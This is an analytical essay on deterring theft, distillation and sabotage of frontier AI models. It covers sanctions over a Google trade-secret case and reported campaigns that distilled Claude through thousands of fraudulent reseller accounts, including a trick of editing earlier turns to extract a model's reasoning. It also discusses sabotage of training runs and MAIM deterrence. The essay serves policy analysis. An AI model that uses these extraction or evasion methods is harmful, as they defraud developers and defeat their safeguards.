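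Of the 22 people charged in these cases, none is known to have been tried. If each had independently faced a 10% chance of arrest, the chance that all of them stayed free would still have been about 10%. The record is therefore consistent with a small risk of arrest, but not a large one. A 2% chance of a ten-year sentence means an average of only about ten weeks in prison, and the certainty of punishment generally deters people better than its severity.

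People who steal secrets for foreign governments are sometimes arrested. In 2018, Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, when he travelled to meet an engineer he hoped would give him secrets about jet engines. An American court later sentenced him to 20 years, though the United States sent him back to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Prosecutors had kept the charges secret until he was in custody. When an indictment is public, defendants can avoid countries where they might be arrested.

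A charged hacker is still penalised by being unable to travel safely to any country that might hand him over, whether to take a holiday, attend a conference or visit a child at university. The restriction can last for decades, because an indictment brought within the time limit, which is five years for most federal crimes, keeps the case open. In the US Department of Justice's *17 Iranians Charged with Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026), an FBI official says the bureau's "memory is long". The State Department also offers up to $10 million for information on where five of the Iranians are, which gives people around them a reason to inform on them.

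Publicity can hurt careers too. An intelligence officer whose photograph is on an FBI poster is less useful for undercover work abroad, although his superiors may see the charges as an honor. Hackers for hire probably have more to lose, because they may want foreign customers or a legitimate job later. Charges that describe attackers' servers and methods can also disrupt their operations, as Mandiant's exposure of a Chinese army unit did in 2013.

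The main argument against charging people abroad is that the hacking often continues. Within months of the 2018 charges, the security firm Secureworks reported new fake university login pages that it linked to the same Iranian group. Chinese break-ins at American companies reportedly declined after the 2014 indictment, but the United States was also threatening sanctions and reached an agreement with China in 2015, so it is hard to say how much the indictment contributed. Charges may also reveal how investigators identified the hackers, and other governments can respond by charging American officers.

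Strong evidence on whether indictments deter hackers is hard to find, because nobody can count the people who turned down a hacking job after reading about an indictment. Public charges probably deter some students, contractors and company employees who hope to live or work abroad. They are unlikely to stop an intelligence service, which can assign the next operation to someone who does not intend to travel.

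### Penalising investors and beneficiaries

Companies that profit from stolen secrets may be easier to reach than the people who steal them. On 19 October 2026, the United States used PAIPA to sanction Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment partnerships linked to the latter. Two of the partnerships are funds, one of which wholly owns the third partnership, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

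OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), published by the Treasury office that administers sanctions, lists five measures against each partnership:

- It freezes property under US jurisdiction and bans nearly all transactions with the partnership.
- It limits loans from US financial institutions to $10 million in any 12 months.
- It bans foreign-exchange transactions under US jurisdiction.
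- It bans bank payments under US jurisdiction.
- It prohibits Americans from buying significant amounts of the partnership's shares or debt.

Some of these sanctions overlap, because a partnership cut off from nearly all transactions could hardly borrow $10 million anyway. Other parties can continue certain transactions until 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

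PAIPA required the government to find only that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from a significant theft of trade secrets since January 2023, not to prove that Ding meant to help China. The sanctions could therefore go ahead two months after the espionage convictions were overturned. Ding's 2022 uploads were too early to count, but some of his later uploads and the December 2023 download fell within the period.

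MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and says it had no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money for an ownership stake. The Wire China reports that Ding signed an investment agreement on 20 November 2023 that gave MiraclePlus 7% of his company. MiraclePlus and the State Department could both be partly right if MiraclePlus signed the agreement but never paid, since Ding's plans collapsed within weeks. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious", threatened unspecified "necessary measures" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

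The sanctions came too late to hurt Zhisuan much, as Ding's lawyers had described it as defunct by the time of his sentencing. MiraclePlus has far more to lose. It has backed the AI company SiliconFlow and the robot maker AgiBot, both of which are considering listings in Hong Kong, and its founder, Lu Qi, is a former Microsoft executive. A day after the announcement, MiraclePlus said it was in talks to have the sanctions lifted, which suggests that it takes them seriously but doesn't show that other investors will change their behaviour.

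The threat of sanctions could make it worthwhile for an investor to check founders more carefully, even if few of them are thieves. Suppose sanctions would cost a firm $50 million and one in 200 of its investments would lead to them. The expected cost is $250,000 per investment, nearly as much as the $300,000 that MiraclePlus normally puts in. A background check that halved the risk would save $125,000 on average, so the firm should be willing to spend tens of thousands of dollars on one.

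Such checks work only if investors can recognise stolen technology. Ding went to some trouble to deceive MiraclePlus. Its staff might have discovered the false reference by calling Google's switchboard, but they should also have asked where the designs came from when he promised to replicate Google's platform. Sanctioning investors who made reasonable checks may lead others to avoid anyone who has worked at an American AI developer, which would harm many honest engineers because a few steal.

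Sanctions on investors are unlikely to deter an intelligence service, which doesn't need venture capital, or a state-owned company with little business in dollars. A thief could therefore seek state money instead, but state investors may want a private partner to vouch for the business. Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, told Ding it would co-invest 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and would also provide computing power if Lu took part in some form. If the risk of sanctions had kept Lu away, Ding might also have lost some of the state's support.

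## Copying a model through its public interface

A rival can get some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on answers from the public interface. The rival doesn't need to work for the developer, as Linwei Ding had to work at Google to copy its files. AI developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation becomes adversarial when a rival does it by deception and against the owner's terms.

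### What the answers contain

A rival can pay for a model's answer once and train on it many times. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A rival can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's work or to write tens of thousands of training exercises for it.

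Distillation transfers only the skills that the rival's queries cover, usually with some loss, whereas stolen weights contain everything the model learned. The rival also still needs a decent model of its own and the chips to train it further, and it can't distill a model that the developer hasn't released. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

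Even so, the option of distilling limits what a break-in is worth. If the weights are worth W to the rival, a distilled model is worth D and distilling costs K, the break-in adds only

W − (D − K)

Suppose the weights are worth $500 million to an attacker, a distilled model is worth $300 million, and distilling costs $20 million. Stealing the weights would then gain the attacker $220 million more than distilling, before the cost of the break-in. With a 20% chance of success and no risk of punishment, the attacker could justify spending up to $44 million on the attempt, compared with $100 million if distillation were impossible.

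### The February 2026 accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to them more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' questions with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

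| Developer | Exchanges | Skills it wanted | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools, operating a computer, vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
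| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using tools | Request data, servers, timing that matched its product plans |

Each account averaged about 700 exchanges, which a keen programmer could produce in a few weeks. Anthropic therefore looked for signs of coordination, such as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

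Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. Outsiders can't check these claims, because Anthropic described its evidence but didn't publish the records. The attributions are probably more reliable than the exchange totals, because counting a developer's exchanges means separating them from those of a reseller's other customers.

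OpenAI and Google made similar disclosures that month, which Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* summarises. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had used third-party routers to get around its restrictions. Google reported that attempts to extract Gemini's abilities had increased over the previous year.

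Moonshot has repeatedly denied distillation accusations and credits its progress to a redesigned software architecture, according to Reuters' *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*. Replies from DeepSeek and MiniMax are harder to find. When US agencies repeated the accusations in September, CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* mentioned a request to DeepSeek for comment but reported no answer.

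### What the campaigns cost

Anthropic hasn't said how long the exchanges were, so any estimate of their cost has to assume a length. The table uses $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million tokens written, the list prices of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models at the time.

| Developer | Short exchanges (2,000 tokens read, 2,000 written) | Medium (20,000 read, 5,000 written) | Long (100,000 read, 10,000 written) |
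|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $5,400 | $20,000 | $68,000 |
| Moonshot | $120,000 | $460,000 | $1.5 million |
| MiniMax | $470,000 | $1.8 million | $5.9 million |
| Total | $0.6 million | $2.2 million | $7.4 million |

Sharing subscriptions among many users would lower these costs, and using Anthropic's most expensive models would raise them. If MiniMax also spent $1 million on staff to write the prompts and filter the answers, its campaign cost between $1.5 million and $6.9 million. This excludes the cost of training a model on the answers, but MiniMax would have had to train its model anyway.

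The gain is harder to estimate. If MiniMax spends $200 million a year on developing models (an invented figure), even the most expensive version of the campaign, at $7 million, would pay for itself by saving just under two weeks of work. Saving two months would be worth about $33 million.

Anthropic identified all three developers behind these campaigns, but they lost little more than some replaceable accounts. Deterrence was weak because identification had almost no chance of leading to a serious penalty, which kept the expected penalty close to zero.

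### The US government's response

On 23 April 2026, the White House released NSTM-4, a memorandum signed by its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios. The memorandum accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. It promises to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate and work with them on best practices. Its only commitment on punishment is to "explore a range of measures". The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

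Two Republican congressmen, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, had introduced a bill with more specific penalties eight days before the memorandum. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, or H.R. 8283, would in its original form work in three steps:

1. Within 180 days, the State Department would determine which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" and which had supplied fraudulent accounts.
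2. It would publish the attackers' names on a public list for up to five years.
3. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add offenders, and companies in which they own at least half, to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology. The president could also freeze their property in the United States and ban transactions with them.

The vote would cover only attacks after the first assessment, so a developer could avoid it by stopping in time. The president's power would also cover earlier attacks. This combination is sensible for deterrence because it gives developers a reason to stop without forgiving everything they have already done.

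The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 without objection on 22 April, but it was apparently still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. Its best chance may be as part of the annual defence bill, where members of Congress are pushing for stricter export controls, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If H.R. 8283 doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress controlled by Democrats.

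In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI jointly published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory to American developers. The agencies add Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic named and allege that the six extracted billions of tokens, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, which suggests that the list prices above overstate what the companies paid.

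Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models DeepSeek used. DeepSeek might have used GPT-5 for later updates to R1 or V3, but that would fall outside the advisory's dates. The mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason to want more of the underlying evidence.

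Chinese officials rejected the accusation. The embassy in Washington called it a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, and the commerce ministry said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Chinese regulators had been less combative in July, in private talks with US officials in Chengdu. They defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments, but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

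The advisory also recommends making distillation less profitable. Developers can vary their models' answers, show less of the reasoning or quietly send suspected distillers to a weaker model, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes. These measures could also give honest customers worse answers without their knowledge. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts belong to distillers. A detector that catches 95% of distillers but also flags 1% of everyone else would flag 950 distillers and almost 10,000 honest customers. A developer should therefore save the harshest measures for accounts with several independent signs of distillation.

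Since then, the government has done more to restrict computing power than to punish distillation. As of mid-October, it had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A bill from 22 October would have the standards agency NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*). On 19 November, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres.

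### The case for phased sanctions

The March article in Just Security argues that developers' own defences will never be enough, because distillers can gain a lot and risk almost nothing. It proposes raising the penalties in three phases. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. It would then cut them off from American cloud computing for training and sanction the individuals and resellers behind the campaigns. If the companies still didn't stop, it would freeze their property and threaten foreign cloud providers that serve them. The government would state from the beginning what the companies must do to have the penalties eased.

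Moving in phases leaves the companies something to lose at each step. The article recommends this over relying on PAIPA, the law on sanctions for trade-secret theft, because it is unclear whether a model's answers count as trade secrets.

Z.AI's record suggests that the first phase may achieve little by itself. The United States put the company, then known as Zhipu AI, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces. The three agencies say it had nevertheless distilled billions of tokens from American models by mid-2026. The listing wasn't a punishment for distillation, so Z.AI had no reason to think that stopping would get it off the list. But the case shows that a company can keep distilling while listed.

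Companies can also avoid a listing by acting through new companies. Just Security cites research showing that listed Chinese technology companies created unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. H.R. 8283 would extend the restrictions to majority-owned companies, but this closes only part of the gap, because the same people could set up a company that the listed one doesn't own. Full blocking sanctions have a similar ownership rule, but they also put pressure on outside suppliers.

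Deterrence also depends on the size of the penalty. In the example above, MiniMax gains about $26 million from distillation after costs. If it sees a 10% chance of sanctions, the sanctions would have to cost more than $260 million to deter it, which exceeds its assumed yearly development budget. An export restriction might not cost it that much, but losing access to foreign computing power and customers could.

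Some critics object to the bill's definition of an attack, which includes training a model on another model's answers in violation of the owner's terms of service, even without fake accounts. These terms are private contracts that companies can change whenever they like. The original bill also counts any foreign attacker as an "entity of concern", so a French start-up that trained a small model on an American chatbot's answers could end up on the public list. A better proposal, relayed in the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. The February campaigns would still qualify if Anthropic's account is right. The same report recommends publishing a summary of the evidence for each name, so that the list doesn't rest on competitors' accusations.

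Nobody outside the Chinese developers knows how much distillation contributes to their models, so it is also unclear how much the sanctions would protect. A US official told Reuters that the US government believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' operations disputed this, saying it was one factor among several. The number of tokens doesn't show who is right. Ten billion tokens are less than 0.1% of the 13 trillion that Huawei reports for training Pangu, but a few thousand well-chosen answers can improve a model far more than the same amount of ordinary text. If distillation contributes little, stopping it would slow Chinese developers less than American officials hope, but the developers would also lose less by stopping, so a smaller penalty could deter them.

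China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. The United States has little domestic capacity to separate heavy rare earths, so this could cost American industry far more than distillation costs AI developers. Just Security suggests reducing the risk by tying each step to documented conduct and preparing for retaliation. This seems wise, but China can still choose a response unrelated to AI.

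Finally, American developers trained their own models on other people's work, often without permission. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's disclosure by accusing the company of "stealing training data at massive scale". The article counters that copyright holders can sue American developers in American courts, that the distillers used tens of thousands of fake accounts, and that the government has a security interest whether or not its companies are innocent. These distinctions are reasonable, but Musk's accusation still weakens deterrence, because public shaming works best when other governments share the accuser's outrage, and many countries have authors and publishers with complaints against the same American companies.

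### What changed after exposure

Public accusations did not stop the campaigns. In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, compared with 16 million in February. It tied more than 23 million of them to Moonshot, nearly seven times as many as before, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The real increase could be smaller, because Anthropic may have become better at spotting distillation and the two counts may cover different periods.

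Technical defences seem to have had more effect. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a trick that could help them extract the model's reasoning. By late November, Z.AI was behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot's work had slowed too, and the company had reportedly begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy.

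These reports come from anonymous sources, and the new limits on computing power make it hard to tell how much of any future delay is due to the safeguards. The threat of punishment may also have had some effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July. One person familiar with the discussions said Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

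Moonshot's reported switch is a clear example of displacement, and Google and Meta could respond by strengthening their own safeguards. But if distillation stops working everywhere, stealing weights becomes more attractive. In the first example, suppose better safeguards reduce the value of a distilled model from $300 million to $100 million. A break-in then adds $420 million in value instead of $220 million, and a rival could justify spending up to $84 million on it instead of $44 million. Developers that make their models harder to distil therefore also have more reason to protect the weights.

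## Deterring states from theft and sabotage

Governments have a difficulty in deterring foreign spies that they don't have with criminals, because almost all of them practise espionage themselves and no general treaty forbids it. Governments that catch foreign spies usually expel a few diplomats or charge a few people, and relations continue much as before. Lohn notes that states are the only attackers who can claim a legitimate use for offensive cyber operations.

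In 2015, the US government discovered that hackers had taken the personal records of more than 21 million people from the office that manages federal employees. Officials suspected China. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said American spies would not have hesitated to do the same. A harsh penalty would have given other governments a precedent for punishing American spying.

American officials have therefore tried to distinguish spying for national security, which they accept, from stealing companies' secrets to help domestic industry. This distinction suits the United States, whose companies own many of the secrets worth stealing. It became harder to defend in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how widely the United States spied abroad. His disclosures gave Beijing a ready answer to American complaints, according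 to SBS's *US, China vow not to engage in economic cyberespionage*.

### The 2015 agreement

The best-known attempt to deter a state from stealing commercial secrets combined public exposure, criminal charges and the threat of sanctions. The United States charged five Chinese army officers in 2014, and by September 2015 it was reportedly preparing to sanction Chinese companies. On 16 September, shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit, President Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*.

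Nine days later, the two presidents announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber-theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. They also agreed to help with each other's cybercrime investigations and to set up a hotline and two high-level working groups (Council on Foreign Relations, *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015*). China soon made a similar agreement with Britain (Observer Research Foundation, *The US-China Cyber Agreement*). The US-China deal did not cover spying for national security (eWeek, *U.S.-China Cyber-security Agreement Lacks Teeth, Has Holes*).

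Some of the best evidence on what happened next comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, the security firm that owned Mandiant. It covers 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. FireEye linked them to 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. Its monthly count of intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

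The fall of about 90% began in mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents met. It was steepest in the summer before Xi's visit, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). The agreement can't have caused the start of the fall or its steepest part, though the threats that led to the agreement might have.

Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, thought that embarrassment over his firm's 2013 exposure of an army hacking unit and the 2014 indictment had both contributed to the decline in break-ins (NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*). The timing fits, since the decline began soon after the indictment and was fastest when sanctions seemed close. But break-ins also fell in 25 other countries, where American charges and sanctions should have mattered less.

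China's own reforms better explain the wider decline. Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes, which would have reduced unauthorised hacking everywhere. The reforms would also have made the 2015 promise easier for Xi to make, because he already wanted to stop some of the operations he was giving up.

A third possibility is that hackers became harder to detect. After a report exposed one group's favourite tool in late 2014, the group built replacements, some designed to avoid detection. FireEye could count only the break-ins it noticed, which depended partly on who its customers were. It also counted all active intrusions each month, so a year-long break-in would presumably appear in twelve monthly totals. If victims began to find intruders sooner, the totals would fall even if the number of new break-ins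 stayed the same.

Chinese hacking didn't stop. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three of them got into four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them. FireEye saw no data leave those firms. In other cases, intruders collected passwords or prepared files for removal.

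Even a confirmed theft might not have broken the agreement, because the promise covered only theft for commercial advantage. Stolen navigation software, for example, can help either an army or a manufacturer, and the victim rarely learns who receives it.

China's restraint did not last. In December 2018, US prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies that manage other firms' computer systems, allegedly in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the campaign violated China's commitments. By then, the United States had imposed tariffs on much of its trade with China, so China had less to gain from restraint.

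The 2015 rule would protect AI developers poorly, because a frontier model has even more uses than navigation software. A state that steals one can plausibly say its intelligence service needs it. A rule against stealing frontier weights for any purpose would be easier to apply, since nobody would have to prove what the thief intended. But the United States would have to stop its own spies from stealing Chinese weights, and China would probably want something in return if it thought it was behind in AI.

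### Disrupting attackers continuously

If an attacker ignores a threat of retaliation, the threat does nothing to stop them until after the damage is done. In 2018, US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, adopted a different approach called persistent engagement. Its supporters argue that rival hackers are in constant contact and that most of their operations fall short of war. A government that waits for an attack serious enough to punish therefore has to tolerate all the less serious ones.

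Under persistent engagement, American teams enter foreign networks to watch hackers prepare, expose their tools and interrupt their operations. On the day of the 2018 congressional elections, for example, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access for a Russian company that ran online propaganda campaigns. Such operations raise the cost of an attack and lower its chance of success. They work even if the attacker fears no penalty, and the government doesn't have to prove anything in public.

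Suppose an operation against an AI developer needs six uninterrupted months, and any disruption forces the attackers to start again. If the chance of disruption is d each month, the average time to finish is

T = (1 − (1 − d)⁶) / (d(1 − d)⁶)

At a 20% chance of disruption per month, the average time rises from six months to 14. At 30%, it rises to 25 months, and by then the model the attackers originally wanted would probably be obsolete.

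The weakness of this approach is that attackers can rebuild, a feature of cyber conflict that Lohn reviews. In December 2023, the FBI removed Chinese hackers' software from hundreds of American routers, but less than a year later security researchers reported that the hackers were rebuilding the network. AI could make recovery faster. If it cut the work in the example from six months to three, attackers facing a 20% monthly chance of disruption would still finish in less than five months on average.

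Persistent engagement also requires the government to keep skilled teams working constantly, whereas a successful threat never has to be carried out. The other side may mistake a team watching its hackers for one preparing an attack. Disrupting foreign servers also does little against an employee who copies files inside the developer's building.

Disruption and retaliation can support each other. An intelligence service that repeatedly loses its tools to disruption may come to expect these losses and choose another target, so disruption can also deter. A government can then reserve its threats of retaliation for the few operations that would do the most harm.

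### A declared policy on attacks against AI

A presidential memorandum of October 2024 made it official US policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services, and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned about rivals free-riding on American innovation. But according to *AI Security Priorities*, the government has not said how it would respond to theft or sabotage, so foreign governments have to guess. If it decides only after a serious attack, it will have missed the chance to deter that attack and will still risk escalation.

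That agenda ranks a national AI deterrence strategy among its ten most important proposals. Under the strategy, the government would prepare graduated responses to different kinds of attack, including the theft of weights, sabotage of infrastructure, attacks through suppliers and coercion of AI staff. For example, the government might answer the theft of a training method with diplomatic measures, the theft of weights with sanctions, and sabotage with something stronger.

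The details would go into a largely classified plan, with only a shorter, vaguer statement made public. This statement, called a declaratory policy, should make clear that attacks have consequences without committing the government to a particular response. A precise public list of thresholds and responses would encourage attackers to stay just below each threshold. It could also force the government to choose between retaliating unwisely and breaking its promise.

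No government office is currently responsible for preparing such a strategy. Preparing one would involve the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and several departments, as well as the companies that own the models. They would need to know which responses existing law allows and how rival governments would interpret them, and to agree in advance on how to act when an accused state denies responsibility.

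*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends defining the events that would activate a response plan and rehearsing the response in regular drills. It also warns that the theft of a powerful model's weights could seriously weaken the government's ability to respond to an emergency. The government can order an American company to shut a model down, for instance, but it can't do the same to a stolen copy abroad. The plan therefore also has to include ways to prevent theft.

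*AI Security Priorities* warns that designating AI assets as strategic targets could advertise both their value and their vulnerability. The invented state service from earlier shows how this could cancel the deterrent effect. It expected to gain $830 million from an attack, after subtracting an expected penalty of $120 million. Suppose a public declaration doubles the chance that identification leads to punishment, raising the expected penalty to $240 million. If the service also concludes from the declaration that the model is worth $5.6 billion instead of $5 billion, its expected gain returns to $830 million.

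Naming protected targets carries little risk of revealing valuable ones when companies already advertise the models, since a foreign service knows they are valuable. The risk is greater for secret projects and unreleased models. The government can reduce it by naming a category, such as the weights of frontier models, instead of particular projects or sites.

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China on advanced AI. Unlike threats, such a channel gives a government a way to ask about a suspicious intrusion before retaliating. It doesn't forbid theft, but the two governments could use it to negotiate a rule on stealing weights.

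Washington also kept up the pressure, sanctioning Chinese investors over the Google theft less than a month later. The combination resembles 2015, except that sanctions were only a threat then, and Xi could hope to avoid them by making a promise. A penalty already in force gives a government a reason to change its behaviour only if the government believes the change will end it.

### Sabotage and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

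A state that can't catch up by stealing a rival's AI may try to slow the rival down instead. Saboteurs could quietly corrupt a training run, disable a data centre or interrupt the supply of chips. The value of the attack is the number of months of delay multiplied by what each month is worth to the attacker.

A developer can reduce the value of sabotage to a rival by saving regular copies of a model during training and checking them for tampering. Suppose a month's delay is worth $500 million to the rival. If the developer takes six weeks to notice corrupted training and has to repeat those six weeks, the attack is worth about $750 million. If it notices after three days, the attack is worth about $50 million. Saved copies help less against physical damage, because the developer still has to replace the machines.

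Some strategists think that the threat of sabotage could be useful. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal with an argument that has four main steps:

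1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that overwhelm its rivals and perhaps defeat their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, every country would be in danger.
2. Rivals can't rely on that state's promises, so they have a strong reason to stop it before it succeeds.
3. They are able to do so, because frontier AI depends on large data centres that are hard to hide or bury, on poorly protected computer systems and on fragile chip supply chains.
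4. A state that expects its project to be sabotaged has less reason to race for superintelligence in the first place.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, rivals would disrupt a project before it finished. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM therefore doesn't depend on attribution. A state that expects sabotage has a reason not to race even if it would never find out who was responsible.

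Hendrycks and Khoja also want to make the stand-off safer. States would discuss which projects they considered intolerable and try mild interference before doing anything destructive. They would also allow some inspection of one another's data centres. In time, inspections could replace spying and sabotage as the main way of enforcing limits. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will accept inspections only if they know rivals can disrupt their projects anyway.

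### Objections to MAIM

The threat of sabotage may not deter a determined state from pursuing an AI project. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try.

Suppose superintelligence is worth W to a state, the attempt costs K, and rivals have a chance s of stopping it. Racing pays if

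(1 − s)W > K

If W is $1 trillion and K is $100 billion, rivals' sabotage has to be more than 90% likely to succeed before racing stops being worthwhile. An additional penalty would lower this threshold. If a sabotaged state also lost $500 billion through sanctions or further attacks, the threshold would fall to 60%.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state that ignored it. The state would have to spend money on protecting its project, which would slow the project down, and it might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to delay a project, but in making it they concede that deterrence has failed.

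Rivals may also be unable to hit enough targets. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Rivals might need to hit fewer sites than that, since few can train a frontier model. But a state that expected an attack could spread its work over more sites, and destroying one data centre might cause only a short delay.

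Another dispute is about when to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. It may be hard to tell when a company has crossed this line, because companies can automate research one task at a time and a rival may not know how much work people still do. Another critic, David Abecassis, objects that recursion might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months or years.

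One argument is that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test where the threshold lies. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a national blackout would be obvious within minutes, whereas a change in how a company does research could stay secret for months.

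AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to observe one another's progress reliably. Even fairly good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that, in a given year, the chance that a rival has crossed the red line is 5%. If spies would detect this 80% of the time but also raise a false alarm in 10% of other years, only about 30% of alarms would be correct. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a project that had not crossed the line.

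This is why Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create this danger with or without MAIM. They are right that states would worry about surprise advances anyway. But if governments treated sabotage as a normal part of the competition, officials might more readily order an attack on weak evidence.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are more doubtful that one state could win decisively, since the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one. If they are wrong, states have much less reason to risk a war over each other's data centres.

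MAIM also conflicts with protecting models from theft, because isolated networks and staff vetting keep out both thieves and saboteurs. An intruder with enough access to copy weights may also be able to alter them. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and rivals might see it that way if a developer reached RAND's highest security level.

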